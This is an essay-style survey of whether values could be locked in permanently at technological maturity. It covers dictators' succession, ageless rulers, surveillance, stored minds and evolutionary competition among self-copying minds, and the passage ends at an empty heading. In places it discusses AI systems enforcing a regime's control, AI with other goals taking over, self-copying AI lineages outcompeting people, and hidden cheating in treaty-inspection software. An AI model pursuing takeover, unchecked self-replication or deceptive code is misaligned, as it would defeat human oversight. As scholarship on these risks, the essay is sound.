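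Foreigners can also change a society without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan thinks the example of other countries also did a lot to weaken communism. Senior communist officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves. They found that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A government can seal its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas. Its neighbours may eventually become so much stronger that they can remove it at little risk to themselves.

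Technological maturity alone would not end conquest, because several countries could reach it together and go on fighting. Conquest would stop only if one power controlled the whole world or defence became much easier than attack. Caplan fears world government most, because a totalitarian one could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival, and its officials would never see a better way of life. He thinks the three totalitarian superstates in George Orwell's novel *1984* could be nearly as stable, since each would only have to keep up with the other two.

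In the past, defenders never kept their advantage for long. Castles and trenches each favoured them until attackers developed a way to beat it. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, attackers would have no new technology left to invent that could overcome it. MacAskill suggests that this could happen in space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. The first division of the stars might then be permanent, although the owners could hold very different values from each other.

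Scholars disagree about how likely one power is to take over the world. *Stable totalitarianism* points out that no totalitarian state has come close. Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a country might do it through a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI, and Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its inventors could exploit it. MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development so much that even a small lead could become decisive. If he is right, Caplan's reply fails, because the leader would have enough power before anyone else caught up. But this argument depends on how fast AI will advance, and there is no historical precedent to test it against.

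### Death and succession

Even a dictator who outlives many enemies eventually has to leave power to somebody else. In *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, Myron Rush described a cycle built into personal dictatorship, in which stable rule leads to a succession crisis that ends in either a settlement or the collapse of the political system.

Caplan thinks succession explains most of the change in the large communist states. After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to replace him. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. His colleagues later removed him and stopped public discussion of Stalin's crimes, but they didn't bring back mass murder. As the veterans of the Stalin years aged, it became harder to find a reliable one to lead the country. In 1985 the leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who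 was 54. Within seven years he had lost control of his reforms and the Soviet Union had collapsed. China changed even faster. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping soon let farmers work largely for themselves and moved the country towards a market economy.

Caplan argues that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems didn't work. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He also thinks both countries could have avoided reform. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hardliners, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

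Caplan admits that a few cases can't prove much, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case. In a later blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that successors tend to be milder because revolutions bring risk-taking fanatics to power, while a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists. If so, the leaders' values would change even if every dictator tried to choose a loyal successor.

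Larger datasets seem to contradict him. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent when a dictator lost power in some other way, such as a coup. According to Good Authority, the dictators who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for the others. They had therefore had more time to build a system that could survive them.

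But a regime can survive while its values change. The Communist Party stayed in power after Mao's death, so by this measure China was stable. Yet within a few years Deng had given up much of what Mao had killed people for. A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime, but someone with different aims can then take control of it.

Medicine at technological maturity could probably stop ageing. Caplan thinks that if Stalin had stopped ageing, there is an 80 per cent chance he would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg disagreed in the podcast episode *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had used a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's yearly risk of losing power depends on age. The risk is high for new dictators, falls as they get rid of their competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because they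 get old. Few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by ambitious people around them. When Sandberg removed the effect of ageing, the average authoritarian leader ruled four years longer than the usual twelve or so.

An average can hide a few extremely long reigns. If 99 dictators in 100 gained nothing from eternal youth and the other gained 400 years, the average gain would be only four years. The exceptions matter most, because one ruler of the right country could be enough to make its values permanent. Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview about personal dictatorships like Vladimir Putin's, reports that after about 20 years in power, such leaders leave office mainly by dying. Ageing therefore limits the reigns of those dictators whom rivals have failed to remove.

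Ageless rulers would still need protection from these rivals. A ruler with a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year has a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the yearly risk falls to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 37 per cent. Stopping ageing would therefore add the most time in power for rulers who were already secure. Prospect reports that Putin and Xi Jinping have discussed how to become immortal, and that Xi has abolished the term limits that Deng had introduced to make successions orderly.

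Citizens who don't age could matter just as much, since the panel studies found that much of the change in public opinion comes from young people replacing old ones. Francis Fukuyama, whom Caplan quotes on Econlib, argues that longer lives would be good for each person but bad for society, because society depends on one generation making way for the next. Sandberg worries more about universities than dictatorships, since a professor who keeps getting better at academic politics might never leave. He suggests term limits for jobs, perhaps of a century. A society that wanted to keep changing could adopt such limits, but people who already held the jobs for life might vote against them.

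### New inventions

Farming let larger groups of people live close together, which favoured societies with rulers and ranks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say such changes can spread when groups whose values suit the new technology gain influence over others, and when individuals adopt practices that have become useful. The printing press instead changed which ideas could spread easily.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks that over long periods values have mostly followed technological and economic change. For example, a new approval of hierarchy or slavery did not cause foragers to take up farming. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stayed the same, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. The guess rests only on an impression of how different the societies were, but if it is roughly right,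 an end to invention would remove the largest cause of change in values.

It would not remove every cause. Garfinkel accepts that some cultural differences are nearly accidental and can last a very long time. Europe has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for more than a thousand years. Vegetarianism has long been much more common in India than in southern China, although the climate and crops are similar. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should promote, cites research on values that have long outlasted the institutions that produced them. It describes values and institutions as holding each other in place, which is why reforms imposed from above so often fail. A society that reached technological maturity would therefore still hold many old values, some of them by accident.

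By definition, no major technologies are left to invent at maturity, and invention would slow before then as the easier discoveries ran out. Better forecasting and medicine could also protect a society against floods, droughts and epidemics, which have often upset the existing order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a coalition with overwhelming power need not wait for maturity to make its values permanent. A new technology might favour people with different values, but probably not by enough for a powerless group to overthrow the coalition.

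Garfinkel doubts that values would drift without limit if technology stood still, and he thinks human biology strongly biases people towards certain values. But at technological maturity, people could edit that biology. Maturity would end the upheaval from new inventions, while also removing something that has kept values within bounds.

### Rebellion

Most rulers depend on people who could turn against them. A coup succeeds when soldiers or officials join it, or when they could stop it and don't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish this from an uprising that wins even though the state's supporters fight it. Rulers could prevent coups by giving the essential jobs to AI systems that reliably share their aims, and could defeat uprisings by having far more force than the population.

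Rebellions don't always change a country's values much. In *Autocratic Breakdown*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and about half of the regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. But even a change between autocracies can matter a lot. The clerics who took over from the Shah of Iran in 1979 also ruled autocratically, but they had very different ideas of how people should live.

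Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make a dictatorship permanent. The later Soviet leaders already kept the country afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and the people who ended the system were at the top of it, so cameras in the streets would not have found them. He worries more about brain scans that could identify secret sceptics in the party, or drugs that could make people docile without making them much less productive. A government might also use genetic tests to keep certain people out of the party, though so many genes influence political views that early tests would miss many reformers.

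Automated surveillance could still matter if rulers didn't trust the population at all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning one AI watcher to every person. In 2022, renting computer hardware that may match a human brain in raw processing power cost about $10 an hour, so a watcher working day and night would cost almost $88,000 a year. If computing became 100 times cheaper, it would cost less than $900. They think a dominant power would need far less control than this, since it could just stop others from building very destructive weapons or settling space without permission.

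All of this requires AI systems that stay loyal, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. The paper argues that a dominant power would face an easier problem than AI companies do, because it could use systems no more intelligent than people, test them for as long as it liked, and ban rival systems. If the problem still proved too hard, the paper predicts that AI systems with other goals would take control, which wouldn't restore the old pattern of human coups and revolutions either.

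### Citizens who approve by design

Twentieth-century totalitarian governments wanted to turn ordinary people into willing servants. In Caplan's account, they used so much terror because people will change that radically only under threat. A government able to edit or design its citizens could get willing servants without terror. Caplan mentions *Brave New World*, a novel in which people want to do what their government asks.

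MacAskill thinks this would be the more likely form of a permanent dictatorship. A ruler would not need to watch people who were certain never to rebel. Suppose a country has 50 million people, and one in ten would join an uprising if it looked likely to succeed. The ruler doesn't know which five million these are, so the secret police have to watch all 50 million. They also have to keep watching, because fear stops people from rebelling without removing their wish to rebel. If the ruler has designed every citizen to approve of the regime, the police have nothing to find. Even if the design failed in one person in a million, there would be only 50 dissidents, and each would have trouble finding another.

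That conclusion depends on the failures being independent. If the same flaw made everyone start to doubt the regime at forty, millions would turn against it within a few years, and a ruler who had given up surveillance might notice too late. A cautious ruler would probably keep testing a sample of citizens, which is much less intrusive than watching everybody.

Ordinary parents could have a similar effect without a dictator. Marta could choose to have a child who would love the orchard as much as she does, and that child could later do the same. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new people who grow up without strong pressure to share their elders' views. If most new minds were designed, as he expects for AI systems and thinks possible for children, the norms popular at the time might last indefinitely.

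He also imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and giving every post in the government, police and army to a copy. Such a regime would have no succession problem, and its officials would all hold the same values, though their interests might differ. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people care about themselves in particular, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Many of Stalin's copies would also want to be in charge. AI systems built to care about the regime and not about themselves would probably work better.

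### Stored minds and majority votes

A government that wants to preserve its founders' values needs some way to apply them to questions the founders never considered. Writing is a poor way to do this. For example, nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds instead, which could be emulations of particular people or AI systems that had questioned the founders about a huge number of difficult cases.

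MacAskill describes how such a mind could enforce a constitution. Engineers would build an AI system to uphold it and store copies of the system in many places. If they suspected that the working systems had drifted, they could consult an original copy. He compares this to the American Supreme Court consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Similarly, a stored copy of Marta's father could tell her whether to keep the orchard alive if it needed more water than the village could spare.

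The stored copy has to survive without errors, and a majority vote can achieve this. Suppose that a bit, which is either a 0 or a 1, has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in any year. If an engineer keeps three copies of the bit and at the end of the year restores whichever value most of them have, the result is wrong only if at least two have flipped. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent, and it falls very quickly with more copies.

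| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion |

If storing a mind took a thousand trillion bits, 31 copies would leave only about a 0.3 per cent chance that any bit was restored wrongly in a million years of annual repairs. Real computer memory is far more reliable than the memory in this example, and engineers know methods that need much less extra storage. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy all 31 if they were in one building, so engineers would have to keep them far apart and replace any that were lost.

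Error correction protects a mind that stays in storage, but a mind that does a job has to learn, and learning changes it even when the hardware works perfectly. Error correction ensures that the computer carries out each step correctly, so if the correct result of reading a persuasive book is a change of values, the computer will make that change.

Voting can still help if the changes are random. Suppose that each of eleven working copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting to the same wrong view on some question. The chance that at least six drift is about 0.03 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the copies will encounter an argument that convinces them all of the wrong view, the chance of a wrong majority is still 10 per cent, and adding a thousand copies wouldn't reduce it.

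Changes in concepts are even harder to deal with. Most goals refer to things in the world, which may turn out to differ from what the goal assumes. Marta wants to honour the wishes of the dead. If a working copy of her father exists, it may be unclear whether he is dead, and the copy may no longer want what he wanted for the orchard. She could preserve her original value exactly and still not know what it requires.

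Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several ways to limit this kind of drift. An institution could often reset its working systems to an earlier, tested state. It could require researchers to get each new idea approved by supervisors, who would be copies of themselves that had spent less time on the problem. If an argument kept corrupting the systems that encountered it, the institution could train simpler systems to recognise the argument and keep it from everyone else. A very cautious institution might stop all philosophical enquiry. Its values could then remain stable even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be allowed to investigate them. It could also halt technological progress, so that fewer new situations arose.

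These measures would have other drawbacks. Someone who is reset every week can't develop much understanding, and doing this to a conscious being could be seriously wrong. A civilization that stopped developing too early might also be unable to leave the Earth before the sun makes it uninhabitable, in one or two billion years.

### How long stability could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could be made stable for millions of years. It could avoid most sources of drift by giving up economic growth and new technology, but it would still face natural disasters. Toby Ord put the risk of a natural existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10,000. If that risk stayed the same every century, a civilization would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for a million years. But the most dangerous events, such as asteroid impacts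 and huge volcanic eruptions, would do most of their damage by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun. A civilization run by AI systems would be less vulnerable to this, because it wouldn't need crops and could get its energy from nuclear power.

They are less sure about trillions of years. A civilization that lasted that long would have to travel to other stars, might meet aliens as powerful as itself, and would depend on physics that people have studied for only a few centuries. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for that long. They consider the case that this is at least plausible fairly robust, and say it deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have thought of every possible source of drift.

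Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They use that time to find a way to stay for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 periods add up to more than 1.3 million years.

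Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, however long it is, they have only a 17 per cent chance of keeping it through all 17. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and they halve it each time, the chance is about 81 per cent. So making each period twice as long as the last is not enough, and the leaders also have to learn from each period how to make the next one safer.

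Leaders who end up ruling for ever might not plan to at first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect advanced AI to speed up wars and shifts of power, so people could see several lifetimes' worth of turmoil in a few years. Leaders might build a very stable system just to stay safe during their own lives, and later find it easy to extend. They could also make society stable in other ways first, then choose its values gradually as they became surer of what they wanted. In that case, there might be no particular moment when values locked in.

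Several powers could also bind themselves by agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes agreements that AI systems could enforce indefinitely, even if all the parties came to regret them. Two countries might sign one to avoid a war and leave their descendants bound by it for millennia.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This is his judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Even if he is right, most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be would remain in 2100, because the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would fall by only about 18 per cent. A third is still a large fall for one century if civilization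 could last for millions of centuries.

### Whether immortality makes values stable

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) criticises an earlier version of this argument, in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson thinks the book mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid change, or, without any ruler, competition could go on so long that the values best at spreading became common everywhere.

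Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but programmers must keep changing it to keep it working properly. Immortality also doesn't give anyone control of the world, since many immortals could compete. He concludes that MacAskill needs a scenario in which one AI system or its owner quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects the winner to meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

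His examples are good evidence against the idea that immortality is enough to make values permanent, but weaker evidence against the whole argument, because firms and nations consist of people who die, leave and disagree. Software is a closer comparison for a stored mind. Anyone can keep an old program unchanged, but the computers and other programs around it change, so its users have to update it or stop using it. At technological maturity those surroundings would change much less, so a stored mind might resemble an old program on a computer that nobody ever replaces.

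MacAskill's 2025 essay answers some of the other points by relying on several mechanisms besides immortality and by allowing for lasting divisions of power as well as a single ruler. He still expects AI to cause a burst of technological progress that leaves one country or alliance dominant. AI has advanced quickly enough since Hanson wrote in 2022 to make such a burst more plausible, but that doesn't show that one group would end up in control.

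### From feasible to likely

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly argues that lasting stability will be feasible. It concedes that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could never change. It also says that most people might reach similar moral views if they reflected for long enough, in which case it would matter less whose values were locked in.

There are still reasons to expect some people to try to make their values permanent. Rulers have tried to entrench their beliefs throughout recorded history, and MacAskill sees no reason why someone who had secured power for ten years would stop there. Keeping power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. A very rich society could also afford permanent stability without making its citizens poorer. The historical record is stronger evidence that people want to control the future than that they would use a tool that bound them as well as their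 enemies.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism arising within the next thousand years at 5 per cent. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would still end at some point. Neither estimate covers a free society that makes its values permanent by choosing what its children will want.

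Some people might use the same methods to keep the future open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that only a few approved processes could change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In his book, MacAskill proposes a long period of debate before humanity does anything irreversible, with international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that this would require a central power strong enough to limit competition worldwide, and he thinks such a power is more likely to freeze values than competition is.

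## Evolutionary models of competition among people who can redesign themselves

Even if no one's values change, a society's values can change through generational replacement or because people with some values multiply faster than people with others. If no power is strong enough to limit this competition, it could continue for as long as civilization lasts. Several writers therefore expect values to drift at technological maturity even if every individual has fixed their own.

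### Why selection would speed up

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their differences affect how many descendants they leave, and that their descendants resemble them. It works slowly in humans because new variants come from random mutation and the shuffling of parents' genes, a generation takes 25 years or more, and children resemble their parents only in part. Breeders estimate the effect of one round of selection by multiplying a trait's heritability by how far the chosen parents differ from the average. Suppose only people one standard deviation above average in devotion to work had children. With a heritability of 40 per cent, roughly the figure for personality, the children would average about 0.4 standard deviations above the old mean.

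Copies of a mind in software would inherit all of the trait, so they would average the full standard deviation. They would also be ready for work at once. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less, because copies need no childhood. No one would have to wait for a lucky mutation, either. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes an employer who regularly saves an emulated worker's state, finds the state in which it worked best, and starts a fresh copy from it for each short task. The gain could be very large, because people's output varies so much with tiredness and boredom.

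Exact copying also protects values from accidental change. This makes lock-in more likely if every lineage has the same values, because selection then has no differences to act on. But if lineages differ, exact copying makes selection among them more effective, because the winners' values aren't diluted in the next generation. The population as a whole could then drift towards the values of the fastest-growing lineages, even if each lineage kept its own values perfectly.

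Technological maturity would also give selection more time. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology now changes too quickly for the practices best suited to it to crowd out the rest. If invention stopped, those practices could keep spreading until they did. The argument for lock-in is therefore right that the end of invention would remove one cause of changing values, but it would also remove an obstacle to another cause, selection.

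### Outsourcers and drudges

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading to good outcomes because it has already produced consciousness, language and reason. He replies that this progress may have been luck. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, any observers would be living on one of the others. And even if the trend was reliable in the past, it could still stop.

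In his "mindless outsourcers" scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them with modules from other minds. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module, and then an executive module that scans its goals and makes its personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be a rich, complex society with nobody conscious in it. *Technology will destroy human nature* takes its example of outsourcing from this scenario.

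If modules work well together only when each is tailored to the others, something like a whole human mind could remain the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to be confident of it. The human mind may be the best design only for brains that can't copy their parts or send each other large amounts of data.

The other scenario is "all-work-and-no-fun". The workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything that people now enjoy for its own sake, such as jokes, dancing, friendship and sport. Enjoying these things helped our ancestors leave descendants, or at least didn't hurt their chances much. Future competition might reward endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The workers might not be miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book on machine intelligence, mentions that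 selection might produce minds that like working, but leaves open whether emulations would be happy doing it all the time. Happy workers would be better off than miserable ones, but most people today would still regard the change as a terrible loss.

Play and art might survive as advertisements. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow it, and a poem could show that a mind has power to spare. Bostrom is doubtful, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copies don't need. Auditors might also inspect a mind directly, as lenders today check bank statements rather than a borrower's watch. And some displays would be little comfort even if they survived, since Kwakiutl chiefs competed for prestige by destroying their own wealth in public.

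### Why the present may be unusual

People today don't try to leave as many descendants as they can. A man who wanted to would donate as much as possible to sperm banks, and very few men do. Bostrom concludes that human nature is in "evolutionary disequilibrium". Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a love of their children, which used to be enough to produce plenty of offspring, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children.

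If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom (2009) expects that people would eventually evolve a direct wish for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture could raise birth rates sooner, and he gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the group has kept growing although many members leave.

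Present prosperity depends on the disequilibrium too, because income per person rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. No economy could keep up with uploads that doubled every few days. Incomes would fall until most uploads couldn't afford another copy, and a government that guaranteed each of them a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. Settling space would only delay this. Even if people expanded at the speed of light, the territory they could reach would grow polynomially, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

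### How long a rare type needs

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models competition between groups with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the group's growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. A group that grows faster than average gains share. With only two groups, the ratio of the faster-growing group's size to the slower's grows by a factor of e^(st) over t years, where s is the difference between their growth rates.

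Suppose one person in a million wants only more copies of themselves, and this group grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. It will match everyone else in number after t years, where 0.000001 × e^(0.01t) = 1. This gives t = ln(1,000,000) / 0.01, or about 1,400 years.

| Growth advantage | Time to half the population | Time to 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points a year | 13,800 years | 18,400 years |
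| 1 percentage point a year | 1,380 years | 1,840 years |
| 10 percentage points a year | 138 years | 184 years |
| Ratio to the others doubles daily | 20 days | 27 days |

The takeover would be hard to notice until late. With a one-point advantage, the fast type would still be only about 2 per cent of the population after 1,000 years. How rare the type is at first also matters surprisingly little. If it started at one in a billion instead of one in a million, it would take about 2,100 years to reach half the population, only 700 years longer.

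A cap on the total population wouldn't help if the fast type kept its advantage, because it would then grow by replacing the others. A cap on how fast anyone may multiply could work. Suppose the fast type starts at one in a million and grows by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 1 per cent. If the law allows nobody more than 1.2 per cent, the fast type takes about 6,900 years to match everyone else in number. If the law allows only 1 per cent, the fast type stays at one in a million. But the cap has to apply everywhere. If a tenth of the fast type lives where it doesn't apply, that tenth matches everyone else in about 1,600 years, only about 200 years later than with no cap.

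A growth advantage is unlikely to stay constant for a thousand years. Fast growers may quarrel with each other, run short of resources, or have children who want something else. The table therefore shows the effect of a lasting advantage and is not a forecast of when the takeover will happen.

### From a local tax to a singleton

Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and their pastimes "eudaemonic agents". Competitors who grow faster could drive them to extinction by taking everything they own, as often happens when one species displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive in the same numbers while controlling an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. One of them might keep an orchard for a million years while the competitors filled the rest of the galaxy. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the competitors would use up matter and energy that could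 have supported far more eudaemonic lives. He also doubts that the owner could defend the orchard forever.

One response is to stop the dangerous types from arising. Preventing copying errors would be fairly easy, but new types could also appear when people combined modules, added abilities, grew up or met new ideas. Preventing all of that might require a society in which nothing changed. Besides, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to get rid of them.

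He prefers to change which types do well, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising people who do their own thinking. Suppose outsourcers and hobbyists each own half of a country's wealth, and the outsourcers' half grows one percentage point a year faster. An annual tax of 0.5 per cent of the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the hobbyists, would make the two halves grow at the same rate.

The hobbyists could pay for their own way of life, but Bostrom gives several reasons why this might not be enough. The outsourcers might steal from them or get laws passed in their own favour. Some of the hobbyists' descendants might lose interest, and the number of hobbyists would keep shrinking unless as many outsourcers took up hobbies. A million people might all want the hobbyists to survive, but each might leave the others to pay.

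The tax has a serious weakness, because it would shift selection from people to countries. A neighbouring country with only outsourcers would grow half a percentage point faster than the country with the tax. If the two started equally rich, the neighbour would own 99 per cent of their joint wealth after about 900 years. A government that foresaw this might abolish the subsidy long before it fell behind.

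Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably control evolution. A singleton would have no outside competitors to punish it for protecting hobbyists. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that nearly everyone shared and enforced, and it could leave most of daily life unregulated. If it settled other stars, it might give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on.

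War between shifting alliances could have the same outcome. If technology let members commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some hobbyists might end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. But that alliance would be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would prefer to form one peacefully.

He doesn't claim that either bad scenario is the default, and he warns that a singleton might become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. His remedy for drift needs the lasting institutions that the historical argument for lock-in relies on. A singleton could use them to lock in only a few rules that keep competition in check, but the same power would let it lock in much more.

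### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi treats a singleton as one of several possible solutions. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. His main historical example is the spread of farming, which nobody could have organised humanity to refuse. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

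According to Assadi, a world government could prevent such a future by banning practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Strong coordination between separate powers could do the same. His example of such coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which divided the water into numbered spots in the 1970s. The fishers drew lots for a starting place, moved along one spot a day, and policed the system themselves. The remaining possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that groups can ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this kind of protection until farmers had ships that could reach them.

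Powers that distrust each other might build robots to enforce their treaties, but they would have to trust the robots' code. Assadi cites a 2015 contest to write nuclear-inspection software that looked innocent but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead.

If competition would determine the future in the absence of all three conditions, the chance that all three are absent is a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

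P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't put numbers into this formula. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 70 per cent chance in that case of no strong coordination, and a 50 per cent chance, given both, of no lasting defensive advantage. The lower bound is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, it falls to about 19 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might collapse after a million years, or never try to limit competition.

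Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. Under the formula, dismissing it takes slightly less confidence than that, since giving each condition an 80 per cent chance yields a bound of only 0.8 per cent. But the conditions probably fail together. Countries that distrust each other too much to form a world government will also find it harder to make treaties, so expecting the first failure is a reason to raise one's estimate of the second.

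### A world that stays crowded

Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* applies similar reasoning to *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom concedes there that status and control over others would remain limited, and Schwitzgebel argues that reproduction would make these limits matter almost everywhere. The first advanced AI system that could copy itself and bind its descendants to a stable design would found a lineage that would grow exponentially if its members multiplied faster than they died. People with no interest in reproducing would still have to compete with this lineage for land and energy. Someone with the technology to turn a mountain into candy, for example, might have to contend with ten thousand other superintelligences that had their own plans for the mountain.

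He does not predict that this competition will be hostile. Evolution often rewards cooperation, and it might favour loyalty, benevolence or good artistic taste. But he thinks any future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage could restart the competition.

How unstable it would be depends on the growth rates. Neighbours would have centuries to notice and respond to a lineage with an advantage of one percentage point a year, but less than three weeks to respond to one that doubled every day. Schwitzgebel also has to assume that the neighbours couldn't defend what they had.

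If he is right, the practical demands that Bostrom compares to an exoskeleton would return. People could still rewrite their motives, but someone who erased their own patience might soon lose their land to a more patient rival. Competition would limit which edits people could make without falling behind, even though the technology allowed all of them. Values would then be less likely to drift at random and more likely to move towards whatever helped their holders compete.

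The same reasoning suggests an objection to MacAskill, who expects some people to use self-modification to lock in their beliefs and preferences. Those people might lose to others who kept the ability to change. The objection is strong against his religious zealot, who can no longer learn from evidence that contradicts the faith. It is weaker against somebody who locks in only a final value. Marta could be permanently devoted to the orchard and still adopt any new method of farming, trading or fighting, unless protecting that devotion required her to lock in much of the rest of her mind.

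### Whether competition selects values at all

The main reply to all these arguments is that a competitor's final values may not affect how well it competes. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with orchards needs energy, territory and weapons, and so does someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually do with them. Assadi credits Shulman with the first argument of this kind and says that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it. Christiano's later essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave the idea its usual name, which refers to people with good values "stealing" whatever strategy works for their rivals.

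If this is right, competition could be fierce for a billion years without changing the mix of values. Assadi's lower bound would then be weak evidence about drift, because it rests on the assumption that competition will push the world somewhere new if nothing restrains it. Competition could still waste resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", separates this kind of waste from cases in which good values are a handicap. In an arms race, all sides would prefer to spend less, so they have a reason to make a deal, but a deal is much harder when one side likes what the others want to prevent.

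Carlsmith also distinguishes between the work, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. A person might likewise send tireless AI systems out to compete and live on what they earn. This partly answers Bostrom's scenarios, because the hobbyist who knits cardigans can be inefficient if AI systems earn the living and stay loyal. The dispute is then about how much of a disadvantage it is to have values that the most ruthless competitor lacks.

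### The cost of having values

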